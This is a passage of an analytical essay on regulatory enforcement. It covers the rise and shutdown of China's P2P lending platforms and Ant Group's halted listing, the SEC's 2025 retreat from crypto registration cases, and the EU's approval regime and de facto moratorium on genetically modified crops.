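China's regulators tolerated online finance as much as online shopping, but in finance the harm fell mostly on savers. In peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, a website matches savers seeking interest with people or small businesses seeking loans. Thousands of these websites failed in the 2010s, many of them frauds, and by mid-November 2020 none remained. Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate whose listing the Shanghai Stock Exchange had halted earlier that month, arranged loans very differently.

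### Alipay and Yu'e Bao

Alibaba created the payment service Alipay in 2004 so that shoppers would trust the sellers on its site Taobao. Alipay held the buyer's money and released it only after the goods arrived. Zhang recounts that such services were in a legal grey area, and that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was ready to go to jail for launching one. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, recognised such services in 2010 and licensed Alipay in 2011.

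In June 2013 Alibaba's financial arm launched Yu'e Bao, a money market fund that let Alipay customers earn more on their spare balances than banks paid. By January 2014 it was the country's largest fund, according to a timeline by China Policy. Large banks began to cap transfers to Alipay in February. Draft rules issued in March would have limited mobile payments to 1,000 yuan each and 10,000 yuan a year, but the final version was less strict. According to Zhang, the central bank at first supported the fund as a way to liberalise the financial system, and set no limits on it until 2017.

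Companies learned from cases like these to launch first and get approval later. That was a reasonable risk for a payment service, which holds a customer's money briefly, but a much greater one for lending, where a loan can take months to go bad.

### How matching became banking

In the original form of P2P lending, the saver lends directly to the borrower and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. The online platform provides information and collects a fee. China's first platform opened in 2007, and demand was strong among both savers and borrowers. *Lessons from the Rise and Fall of Chinese Peer to Peer Lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) reports that most platforms offered savers between 12% and 24% a year, while banks paid 3.3%. Only 14% of small Chinese firms had a loan or credit line.

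Savers wanted their money guaranteed, and most platforms soon began to guarantee the principal and interest, either themselves or through an associated company. Many also made the loans themselves, so savers and borrowers had contracts with the platform rather than with each other. An executive whom Chen, Deakin and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation* described a platform that charged borrowers 30% a year, paid savers 10%, and used the difference to cover its risk. This is essentially what a bank does, but the platforms had no banking licence and very little capital.

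In mid-2014 the average lending platform had registered capital of 23.7 million yuan ($3.8 million). If it had guaranteed 500 million yuan of loans, losses of 5% would have used up all of that capital. The platform could then ask its shareholders for money or pay its earlier savers with deposits from new ones, which is a Ponzi scheme. Other platforms were scams from the start. Competition added to the problem because savers could not tell which platforms were sound. Martin Chorzempa, who studies Chinese financial technology, told Future Nexus that size was the only signal of trustworthiness, so platforms rushed to grow and had "little incentive to be a good actor".

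Chen, Kavuri and Milne say regulators allowed this because the government wanted a new source of credit for small businesses and underestimated the danger. P2P loans were tiny compared with the assets of China's banks, and officials apparently tolerated the platforms partly because they believed they could close the industry in the worst case. They may also have known very little about it. A local official in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the banking regulator hardly knew what P2P firms were doing.

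American regulators acted much sooner than Chinese regulators, despite America's reputation for permissionless innovation. China issued its first specific rules on P2P lending eight years after its first platform opened. In the United States, P2P lending began in 2006, and in 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered one of the first platforms, Prosper, to register the notes it sold to savers as securities. The cost of registration drove out all but two platforms.

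### The duties on paper

Before July 2015, P2P platforms were subject only to general criminal, consumer and securities law, and it was unclear which regulator was responsible for them. Some local governments promoted the industry. In 2014 Shenzhen's city government issued a policy to support internet finance, hoping to strengthen the city's position as a financial centre.

In a speech on 12 July 2015, reported by the insurer CPIC (2016), the head of the central bank's legal department called for an encouraging and inclusive attitude to online finance without weakening risk prevention. Six days later the central bank and nine other bodies issued *关于促进互联网金融健康发展的指导意见* (2015), the Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Healthy Development of Internet Finance. These guidelines call for "moderately loose" regulation that leaves room for innovation. Their five principles are that supervision should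 be lawful, moderate, tailored to each type of business, coordinated and innovative. The guidelines did not use the term "inclusive prudence", but they described the same approach two years before Premier Li urged departments to adopt it.

The government already knew about the harm. In Huanqiu's *P2P平台须将资金交由银行业金融机构存管*, a report on the new guidelines, a central bank official says that the industry lacked entry requirements, rules and supervision, and that some operators had run off with customers' money.

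The guidelines did contain real duties. Platforms could only provide information and match savers with borrowers. They could not guarantee loans or raise funds illegally, and they had to keep customers' money at a bank. The China Banking Regulatory Commission was to supervise them. Borst explains in *China Sets the Rules for Internet Finance* that other agencies were to oversee payments, insurance and fund sales.

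Five months later Ezubao, one of the largest platforms, collapsed. About 95% of the projects it had advertised to savers were fake. Some 900,000 people lost about 50 billion yuan, an average of roughly 55,000 yuan each, and there were protests in 34 cities.

In April 2016 the State Council ordered a special nationwide clean-up of internet finance, a case of campaign enforcement. Researchers at the state-owned bank ICBC wrote in *互联网金融专项整治风暴及其影响* (2016) that late and inadequate supervision had directly prompted the campaign.

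The China Banking Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities of Peer-to-peer Lending* (2016), issued in August, repeated the five principles of 2015 but set out duties in much more detail. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan from one platform and 1 million yuan from all platforms together. For companies, the limits were 1 million and 5 million yuan. Platforms had to publish information about themselves and their borrowers and register with the local financial authority. They had 12 months to comply.

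Many agencies shared enforcement. The banking regulator wrote the rules and oversaw the platforms' conduct, while provincial governments supervised the platforms as institutions. The police handled financial crime, and two more agencies dealt with telecommunications and online content. Guo (2016), in *金融央地关系视角下的 P2P 网络借贷监管*, pointed out that this arrangement had a basic weakness because a platform could register in one province and lend in all of them, while local governments' attitudes to the industry ranged from enthusiastic to unwelcoming. In Shenzhen, the draft registration rules made the city and its districts responsible for checking an industry that the city had promoted a few years earlier.

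Platforms kept breaking the rules for years. In December 2017, 29 months after the guidelines banned guarantees, a Shanghai compliance checklist for officials still included looking for platforms that promised to protect savers' principal.

### From thousands of platforms to none

The platform counts below come from an industry yearbook, reproduced in the Japanese article *中国 P2P貸出市場の現状に関する考察* ("A study of the current state of China's P2P lending market"), and from Han (2019), in *China’s Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking*. The lending figures come from the two academic papers and, for 2018, from China Banking News.

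| Year | Platforms | New loans in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 55 | $0.5 billion |
| 2012 | 132 | $3.2 billion |
| 2013 | 572 | $15.9 billion |
| 2014 | 2,251 | $37.9 billion |
| 2015 | 3,464 | $147.3 billion |
| 2016 | 2,568 | $309.6 billion |
| 2017 | 2,240 | $415 billion |
| 2018 | 1,021 | 36% less than in 2017 |
| November 2019 | 456 | |
| Mid-November 2020 | 0 | |

The last figure is official and comes from Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020). Officials put the peak at about 5,000 platforms, while the research portal Wangdaizhijia counted just over 3,600, according to Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2019).

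The number of platforms peaked in 2015, but annual lending nearly tripled over the next two years, after the government had issued its guidelines and while the campaign was under way. Savers were putting in more money than ever, even though the falling number of platforms made it look as if enforcement was working.

Failures were worst in 2018, when about 1,300 more platforms failed or got into serious trouble, trapping another 143 billion yuan of loans from 1.6 million savers. That was about four-fifths of all the money the tracker counted as trapped by mid-2019. The authorities in Hangzhou, where many platforms were based, turned two sports stadiums into centres for receiving complaints.

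The clean-up itself probably caused some of these failures. Savers panicked and withdrew their money, which brought down more platforms. Chen, Deakin and colleagues suggest that some borrowers stopped paying because they hoped their platform would fail before it could sue them. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with savers' money just before major political events, perhaps because they expected the police to be more alert.

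Registration eventually became the means of closing the industry. On paper, local authorities had to register any platform whose documents were in order, and registration was not an endorsement. However, the guidelines let existing platforms apply only after they had been through the clean-up. The government postponed the deadline from June to December 2018. In April 2019, the media revealed a plan, never officially published, to require national platforms to have 500 million yuan of capital. Hunan, Shandong, Chongqing and Henan announced that none of their platforms had passed.

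Outstanding loans fell from 1.3 trillion yuan in June 2018 to 541 billion in November 2019. That month, regulators offered the remaining platforms a way to become small-loan companies. China Banking News counted 29 remaining platforms in June 2020, 15 at the end of August and three at the start of November.

Even a careful reading of the rules would not have predicted this. Chen, Kavuri and Milne thought the government originally meant to remove only the weaker platforms, and they cite a forecast of about 100 survivors. The language of tolerance also lasted until the end of the clean-up. Asia Financial's report on that stage describes regulators as encouraging innovation and tolerating trial and error.

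### Ant Group's loans and its lost listing

Ant used its position in payments to arrange small loans for hundreds of millions of people and businesses. Banks supplied almost 98% of the money and bore nearly all of the losses, but Ant kept a large share of the profits from interest. P2P platforms, by contrast, had promised to cover losses that they could not afford. Either arrangement can encourage reckless lending, because somebody other than the platform pays for most of the bad loans.

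Ant earned almost 90% of its revenue from financial services, but it presented itself as a technology company. Six months before the planned listing, it changed its name from Ant Financial to Ant Group. Investors valued technology companies far more highly than banks, and a technology company could hope to avoid banks' capital requirements. The securities regulator, which wanted a success for Shanghai's new technology market, fast-tracked the listing.

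In a speech at a financial summit in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, Jack Ma accused state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality and called the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, a club for the elderly. On 3 November, 48 hours before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's listing, citing changes in the regulatory environment. Ant had expected to raise $37 billion from the listing.

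Regulators then told Ant to "cut off" improper connections between its payment service and its financial products, according to the Financial Times' *Ant ordered to restructure by Chinese regulators*. Analysts thought this could severely weaken its lending business. Ant also had to get a financial holding company licence, and the matter was still unresolved in July 2023, according to Caixin (2023).

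On 7 July 2023 regulators announced a penalty of 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) against Ant Group. The total included confiscated illegal income (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The violations concerned corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, money laundering controls and other matters. Ant also had to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which users shared medical costs, and compensate its users (Xu, 2023, *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M*). Regulators fined Tencent 2.99 billion yuan the same day (Fortune, 2023). Five days later, Premier Li Qiang met platform companies and promised more transparent and predictable regulation (Asia Business Daily, *Is China Ending Its Crackdown on Big Tech*).

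### Reprisal or overdue supervision?

Many Western media outlets presented the halt as a punishment for Ma's speech. The timing supports this view, since Ant's lending model had not changed in the ten days since he spoke and its 98% figure was in the listing documents. The Wall Street Journal, which Zhang cites, reported that President Xi Jinping had personally stopped the listing. A government investigation had found politically connected investors behind Ant's complicated ownership structure, and this reportedly gave the leaders another reason to act.

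On the other hand, the central bank had wanted to regulate Ant more strictly for years. It was drafting capital and risk rules for companies like Ant in 2018, and it issued measures against risky digital lending in the summer of 2020. It then published draft guidelines, after Ant applied to list, that would treat Ant as a financial holding company. Zhang therefore sees the speech as Ma's last attempt to lobby against rules he knew were coming. State banks, which had to bear the defaults, also had reason to support those rules.

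The central bank's long campaign better explains what regulators demanded from Ant, since the main demand predated the speech, but the speech probably better explains when and how they acted. A regulator concerned only about risk could have settled the capital rules before anyone approved the listing, and spared investors the confusion. Still, halting the listing late was better for prospective shareholders than letting it go ahead, because they would have paid a technology company's price for a business that was about to face rules more like a bank's.

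### What savers lost and what firms paid

In August 2020, China's chief banking regulator said that P2P platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan. By February 2021, police had recovered a little over 80 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). That is about a tenth, although savers may have recovered more later. Caixin's *China’s 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reports that the platforms had 50 million investors at their peak.

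The tracker's figure is much lower, at 177 billion yuan trapped in failed platforms by mid-2019, but it is clearly incomplete. It counts only 272,000 investors across all the failures up to the end of 2015, less than a third of the number who invested in Ezubao alone.

Ant's penalty was less than 1% of the 800 billion yuan in losses, but Ant did not cause those losses, so the comparison doesn't show whether its penalty was fair. The P2P platforms that did cause them typically had too little capital to pay a fine that matched the harm they could do, and a fine would have left even less for savers. The authorities instead detained or prosecuted many platform owners, while others fled. The threat of prison may deter fraud, but it does little to stop an honest owner from guaranteeing more loans than the company can cover. Capital requirements or prior approval would have addressed that problem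 before savers handed over their money.

### Which account fits

P2P lending fits the delayed reversal account more closely than any of the earlier cases. Regulators did little for eight years, savers suffered visible losses, and enforcement then became so severe that no platform survived. Xi and Li Keqiang were in office from before Ezubao's collapse until the last platforms were gone. But the change was slower than the account suggests, since the first guidelines came before Ezubao collapsed and lending kept growing until 2017.

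The binding default account helps explain the final stage. Once platforms had to register to operate, officials could close the industry by registering none of them. The 2015 principles did not give officials that power, and repeating them in the 2016 rules did not make enforcement gentler.

Ant fits the pattern of delayed reversal less well, because regulators stopped its listing before its loans had caused a crisis. Zhang argues that the P2P frauds and the troubles of two large conglomerates had already made China's leaders very sensitive to financial risk. If she is right, regulators stopped tolerating Ant partly because of other companies' failures. A company in Ant's position could have better predicted its treatment from the complaints in Hangzhou's stadiums than from the promise of "moderately loose" regulation.

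## Crypto-assets and the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, relaxed its enforcement on crypto-assets, the digital tokens that people trade on shared ledgers called blockchains. Chinese regulators had done the opposite with online lenders, first tolerating them and later closing them. Until January 2025, the SEC's leaders maintained that existing law covered most tokens, and they sued companies that had not registered. Their successors dropped several of those suits within months. Congress had not changed the definition of a security in the meantime, so a new statute cannot explain the change in enforcement.

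### The Howey test

A company that offers securities to the public must register the offering with the SEC and publish detailed information, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities generally have to register as well. The statutory definition of a security includes stocks, bonds and notes, but also "investment contracts", a term that neither Congress nor the SEC has defined. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in a case against the W. J. Howey Company, which sold plots of Florida orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees. Under the Howey test, a transaction is an investment contract if someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others.

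The court wanted a definition flexible enough to cover schemes not yet invented. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint release by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, says tokens are hard to fit into that definition because people control blockchain networks to very different degrees and the networks keep changing.

Suppose a start-up sells a token to pay for a network it has yet to build. The buyers rely on the start-up's work, so the sale looks like an investment contract. Five years later the network runs without the start-up, and people use the token to pay fees on it. Buyers may still hope the price will rise, but they no longer depend on any particular company to raise it. At some point the token stopped being part of an investment contract, but the test has no rule for deciding when. It is also unclear whether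 someone who buys the token from a stranger on an exchange is investing in the start-up's enterprise at all. The SEC can claim authority over most of the industry if it answers both questions broadly, but over little more than fundraising if it answers them narrowly.

### "Regulation by enforcement"

The SEC applied the test to tokens in a 2017 report on an organisation called The DAO. The following year a senior official, William Hinman, said in a speech that neither Bitcoin nor Ether was a security, because their networks were decentralised. In 2019 SEC staff published a framework for applying the test, but most companies learned the SEC's view of particular tokens from its lawsuits. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement* counts 70 crypto actions under Jay Clayton, who chaired the SEC from May 2017 to December 2020, and 125 under Gary Gensler between April 2021 and the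 end of 2024.

Gensler presented his policy as continuity. He accepted that Bitcoin was not a security, but otherwise held that companies selling tokens had to follow "time-tested securities laws" like everybody else. His enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, accused the industry of using "verbal gymnastics" for a decade to seek special rules.

Critics called this "regulation by enforcement", meaning that the SEC sued companies when it should have written rules suited to tokens. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, agreed. Peirce complained that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried". Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, petitioned the SEC for specific rules in July 2022. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. It also rejected the petition that year, with Peirce and Uyeda dissenting (Blockworks,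 *Coinbase says full dismissal of SEC lawsuit is imminent*).

Companies had known since 2017 that the SEC would apply the Howey test to tokens, although the critics were right that no rulebook set out their duties. Judges agreed with much of what the SEC argued against the token issuers Telegram and Terraform, and later against Coinbase. A company that launched an unregistered token was usually taking a known risk, even if it could not tell how large the risk was.

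### The change of 2025

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and Gensler left the same day. Uyeda became acting chair of a three-member, Republican-controlled commission, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025). On 21 January, Uyeda set up a Crypto Task Force to distinguish more clearly between securities and other tokens.

A month later, the SEC replaced its crypto enforcement unit with one responsible for cyber misconduct and emerging technologies in general (Cozen O'Connor, *SEC Crypto 2.0*). The next day, Coinbase announced that SEC staff had agreed to drop the case against it (Weiss and Schwartz, 2025, *Coinbase says SEC agrees to right 'major wrong' and dismiss consequential lawsuit*). The SEC formally dismissed the case on 27 February. By the end of May, it had dismissed seven crypto cases, including those against Binance and Payward,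 the company behind the exchange Kraken.

Four of the seven dismissals came before Paul Atkins became chair in April. In his first statement, quoted in Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025), Atkins promised to end the agency's "waywardness" and return it to its core mission. He wanted the SEC to focus enforcement on fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust, and to make policy by writing rules. For most tokens this comes close to permissionless innovation, since issuers could launch freely and the SEC would pursue those who cheated.

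### Fraud cases and registration cases

Cornerstone Research's figures can be used to roughly separate the two kinds of case. The 2025 figures come from its *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration*.

| Year | Crypto actions | Alleging fraud | Not alleging fraud | Monetary penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29 | 18 | 11 | $1,328 million |
| 2021 | 20 | 13 | 7 | $807 million |
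| 2022 | 30 | 21 | 9 | $241 million |
| 2023 | 47 | 28 | 19 | $248 million |
| 2024 | 33 | 24 | 9 | $4,982 million |
| 2025 | 13 | 8 to 13 | 0 to 5 | $142 million |

Most of the cases without a fraud allegation concern a failure to register. Many fraud cases also include a registration charge (13 of the 24 in 2024), so the division between fraud and registration cases is imperfect.

The monetary totals are a poor guide to how intensely the SEC enforced the law. They include illegal gains that defendants had to give up, with interest, and a single case dominates the total in two of the years. Terraform's settlement, reached after a jury found the company liable for fraud, accounts for $4.55 billion of the 2024 total. Excluding that settlement raises the 2025 total from less than 3% of the 2024 total to about a third.

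Five of the 13 actions in 2025 date from Gensler's last weeks. His successors brought the other eight, all of which alleged fraud. As their statements implied, they stopped bringing cases without a fraud allegation.

Fraud cases also fell, from 24 to at most 13, although the new leaders had named fraud as their priority. The SEC (2026) explained in its results for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 that fraud cases often take two years or more to develop. That is plausible, but a new chair also inherits investigations already under way. A shortage of complaints is unlikely to explain the drop, since the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that fiscal year, though not all of them concerned crypto.

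A general decline in SEC enforcement probably explains much of the fall in crypto fraud cases. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the SEC brought 583 actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024 and 348 in fiscal year 2026, a drop of 40%. Crypto fraud cases fell by between 46% and 67%. A general decline cannot explain why registration cases stopped entirely.

The SEC's crypto enforcement peaked at 47 actions in 2023, the year after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, under the same chair. Some of the increase was already on its way before the collapse in November 2022, because the agency had announced a larger crypto enforcement unit that May. The peak therefore can't be attributed entirely to delayed reversal.

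### Did the statement cause the drop?

On 27 February 2025, the SEC (2025) gave the task force's pending work as its reason for dropping the Coinbase case. The task force was then 37 days old and had not yet held its roundtable on when a token counts as a security. The SEC did not publish its own interpretation of that question until March 2026. Enforcement therefore changed more than a year before the agency had worked out what its new policy required, although its stated reason implies that the policy caused the dismissal.

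The case was also going fairly well for the SEC. In March 2024 the judge had dismissed only some of the claims against Coinbase. SKrypto's *Reversal of Fortune*, a post on a legal blog, interprets that decision as suggesting "the case was all but over". Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift* notes that the judge let Coinbase appeal before trial in January 2025, so the company still had some hope. Even so, an agency that only wanted to save money on weak cases would be unlikely to have started with this one.

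The SEC's explanations changed. In 2025 it said that its dismissal of the Coinbase case did not rest on any assessment of the merits, according to SKrypto's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*. In 2026, when it released its fiscal year 2025 results, it cited seven registration cases against crypto firms as examples of what it now viewed as a misinterpretation of the securities laws.

Uyeda and Peirce's views on crypto affected enforcement once they had the votes to act on them. Their case is the best test of whether stated views had an effect of their own. Uyeda had criticised the SEC's approach since at least 2022 and Peirce since at least 2023, while they were in the minority, and the number of actions rose from 30 to 47 during those years. When they gained control in January 2025, they expressed much the same view, and new registration cases stopped.

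The drop also coincided with the change in control. The SEC brought nine crypto actions in the less than three months before Gensler left, four in November and December 2024 and five in 2025. It then brought eight in the remaining eleven months of 2025. The agency's new leaders accuse their predecessors of rushing to file cases before the inauguration, which would exaggerate the contrast. But the election alone evidently did not stop Gensler's staff from bringing cases.

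Staffing figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. An average of 8.3 attorneys led or supervised each crypto case under Gensler, compared with 5.9 under Clayton. After the change in leadership, the SEC lost staff and reorganised its enforcement division, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Having fewer attorneys could explain why the SEC brought new cases more slowly, but not why it gave up the Coinbase case after more than a year and a half of work, or why it kept most of its fraud cases. At the end of 2024, 51 crypto suits were pending in court, of which 41 alleged fraud. The SEC dismissed only seven suits in 2025, so at least 34 of the 41 fraud suits were not among them.

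The common cause account therefore fits best, but a simple division between Republicans and Democrats does not explain the record. Under Clayton, whom Trump appointed in his first term, the SEC brought roughly nine crypto cases a year that did not allege fraud. It brought roughly eleven a year under Gensler and none under the Republican commissioners of 2025. Anyone could have forecast this drop before the inauguration from the written dissents of the two people about to take charge, whereas a forecast based on the president's party would have been wrong.

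### What judges could and could not stop

Judges can check an agency that reads a vague test too broadly, as the case against Ripple shows. The SEC sued the company in December 2020, at the end of Clayton's term, over sales of its token, XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had sold unregistered investment contracts to institutions, but that its sales through exchanges were not investment contracts. Buyers on an exchange could not know whether their money was going to Ripple or to another seller.

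Judges in the Terraform and Coinbase cases rejected part of this reasoning, that a buyer must deal directly with the issuer. Companies therefore faced conflicting answers to one of the most important questions about the Howey test. When the SEC dropped the Coinbase case, it also ended an appeal that might have settled the question.

In August 2024 Judge Torres ordered Ripple to pay a civil penalty of more than $125 million. The SEC's new leaders later agreed with Ripple to reduce it, but on 26 June 2025 she denied a motion to reopen the case (order cited in Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Enforcement*, 2025). The case ended in August 2025 with the penalty unchanged, according to *SEC Crypto Enforcement by the Numbers*.

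A judge can thus narrow the SEC's claims and hold it to a judgment it no longer wants, but cannot make it continue a case. The SEC and Coinbase ended their case with a joint stipulation, which does not need a judge's approval. Courts were a much stronger check on Gensler's broad reading of the law than on his successors' decision not to enforce it.

### New rules and a stalled bill

In March 2026 the SEC published its interpretation of how the Howey test applies to tokens. The SEC sorts tokens into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value) and securities. A digital commodity gets its value from a working network and from supply and demand, and is not itself a security. The SEC names 16 main examples, including Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, the token at the centre of the Ripple case.

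The SEC acknowledges that the Howey test remains binding and that a company can still sell a digital commodity as part of an investment contract. This resembles Judge Torres's distinction between the token and the way Ripple sold it, and it leaves the agency considerable discretion. Mondaq's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* explains that an issuer may be making a securities offering until it has completed or publicly abandoned the work it promised.

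Staff must follow the interpretation when they enforce the law, so the stated philosophy may now affect enforcement independently of the views of those in charge. That effect would be hard to detect while the people who wrote the interpretation still run the agency. The interpretation is also easy to replace, because the SEC did not have to seek public comment before issuing it, and a future commission could presumably withdraw it the same way.

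A formal rule would be more durable. On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would exempt some token offerings from registration. One exemption would let an issuer raise up to $5 million over four years, and another would allow up to $75 million in 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026). Randall (2026), in *Atkins*, adds that the proposal includes a safe harbour from classification as a security. Atkins himself says, however, that only Congress can provide a lasting framework.

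Congress has so far provided part of one. The GENIUS Act of 2025 regulates stablecoins, but it became law in July, after the SEC had dropped all seven cases. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the broader CLARITY Act would set the first rules for the whole crypto sector. On 15 September 2026 a motion to move the bill forward failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, when it needed 60 to pass. The bill was still stalled on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

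For most tokens, the legal default still depends on how the SEC reads the 1946 Howey test. The FTC's default on adults' data survived several changes of president because the statute required the agency to prove deception or injury. The Howey test settles the status of most tokens less firmly, and Uyeda and Peirce changed the SEC's position within about five weeks of gaining control. Unless Congress acts, their successors could start suing unregistered exchanges again, but they could not bring the same claims against Coinbase because the SEC agreed never to refile them.

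## Genetically modified crops in the European Union

A genetically modified crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Most of those on the market tolerate weedkillers, produce their own insecticide, or both. Nobody in the EU may plant or sell one until the authorities approve it. An American company can issue a crypto token and see whether the SEC objects, but a seed company in Europe has to wait for a decision, so officials can keep its product off the market by not deciding.

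### From application to decision

The EU has required approval for genetically modified crops since it passed a law in April 1990, before the Maastricht Treaty committed it to precaution. The directive that replaced this law in 2001 cites the precautionary principle in its first article and again in its instructions for assessing environmental risk. Crops for food or animal feed come under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 on genetically modified food and feed* (2003), which refers to the general principles of EU food law, one of which is precaution.

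Under the 2003 regulation, approval takes up to five steps:

1. The company applies through a national authority. It supplies safety studies, a method for detecting the crop, and a proposal for labelling. If the product contains living seeds or plants, it adds an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan.
2. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the evidence and publishes an opinion. It aims to finish within six months, but the clock stops whenever it asks for more data.
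3. The European Commission drafts a decision. It must take EFSA's opinion into account but can also weigh "other legitimate factors", and it has to explain any departure from the opinion.
4. Representatives of the member states vote. They need a qualified majority to accept or reject the draft, which now means 55% of the countries with 65% of the EU's population.
5. If neither side has a qualified majority, the governments vote again in an appeal committee (until 2011, in the Council of ministers). If they are still deadlocked, the Commission decides.

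Suppose countries with 45% of the population vote for a crop, countries with 40% vote against it, and the rest abstain. Neither side reaches 65%, so the Commission has to decide. Such deadlocks are normal. In a 2007 case described on EU Monitor, a site that follows EU lawmaking, the member states' committee gave no opinion in time, and the Council then let its own three-month deadline pass.

Throughout, the company bears the burden of proving that the crop will not harm people, animals or the environment. By this test, the EU applies the strong version of precaution to modified crops.

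### How approvals stopped without a law

The EU approved 18 genetically modified organisms between 1994 and 1998 and none after October 1998, according to *Canada Initiates WTO Proceedings against the European Union on GMOs*, a chronology by the Canadian government, which later took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Legislators had not changed the law, and companies could still apply. Twelve applications were pending when Canada wrote the chronology, six of them for canola that Canadian farmers were already growing.

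In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients through the food chain. The same month, Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach". The two groups made up 11 of the 15 member states.

These declarations came eight months after approvals stopped, so they cannot have caused the stoppage, although they probably prolonged it. The requirement for prior approval cannot fully explain it either, because the EU had cleared 18 organisms under the same requirement. But the requirement did make delay effective, because reluctant governments could block approvals just by preventing a decision, without having to pass a ban or prove a danger. A change in national politics explains why the stoppage began when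 it did.

In October 2002 the Commission's spokeswoman said there was "no legal basis for the moratorium" and called it a political problem. The health commissioner, David Byrne, said the issue was consumer choice, not public health. Governments kept adding conditions. After ministers agreed on labelling and tracing in December 2002, Denmark wanted liability rules before the moratorium ended. A month later, nine countries demanded rules to keep modified and ordinary crops apart before any more seeds were approved for planting. The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, predicted that some governments would "take every chance to move the goal posts".

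The labelling and tracing rules became law in September 2003. The Commission then sent the Council a proposal to allow Bt11, a modified sweet corn, as food. Just Food quoted the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, as saying it was "only logical" to move ahead with pending applications now that a strict system was in place. The Commission authorised the corn in May 2004, after the governments again failed to agree.

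### The WTO case

The United States, whose regulators had already cleared many of these crops, complained to the WTO in May 2003 along with Canada and Argentina. The panel issued its 1,087-page report in 2006.

The EU told the panel that there had been no general moratorium, which seemed inconsistent with what its own spokeswoman had said in 2002. The panel found that there had been one. According to the summary of the ruling in InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the moratorium was "general" because it applied to every pending application and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel concluded that five member states, the Commission, or both had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do.

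WTO rules require countries to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, explain that the panel cared more about the reason for a delay than about its length. Regulators could take as long as they reasonably needed to check a product. The complainants failed to show undue delay for one modified potato, even though its application had been pending for more than seven years.

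The panel rejected two possible justifications for the general moratorium. The first was that the EU's old rules were inadequate and it had to wait for better ones. The panel answered that the EU could have attached labelling or tracing conditions to individual approvals. The second was that the science was still developing, which called for caution. The panel accepted that regulators may be cautious, but thought unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline" of the deadline. Scientific uncertainty might justify refusing a crop or approving it with conditions, but it did not prevent the EU from reaching a decision.

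Distinguishing refusals from indefinite delays is useful for predicting enforcement from a precautionary principle. A company can challenge the reasons for a refusal or answer them with new data, but an indefinite delay gives it nothing to answer. Both keep the product off the market, so a count of refusals would have made the EU look lenient during the years when it approved nothing.

The panel did not have to rule on whether the crops were safe, and did not, because the complainants had challenged only the EU's failure to apply its approval laws, not the laws themselves. It also did not have to decide whether science supported the moratorium, because it classed the moratorium as a decision about procedure and not as a health measure. Several EU countries had also banned crops that the EU had already approved. For these bans, the panel asked only whether each rested on a proper risk assessment.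 It found that none did, although there was enough evidence to carry one out.

The Commission called the WTO's ruling obsolete. According to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*, the EU had taken ten decisions on genetically modified products since the case began and was reviewing more than 30 other applications. American industry groups, which had an interest in a high estimate, put their lost exports at $300 million a year.

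### Imported but not planted

After 2004 the EU approved modified crops for food and feed far more often than for cultivation. By spring 2015 more than 50 modified plants were cleared for food and feed. Since the moratorium, the EU had cleared only one for cultivation, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. The EU's General Court annulled that approval three years later because the Commission had skipped a procedural step. That left MON810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, as the only modified crop farmers could grow.

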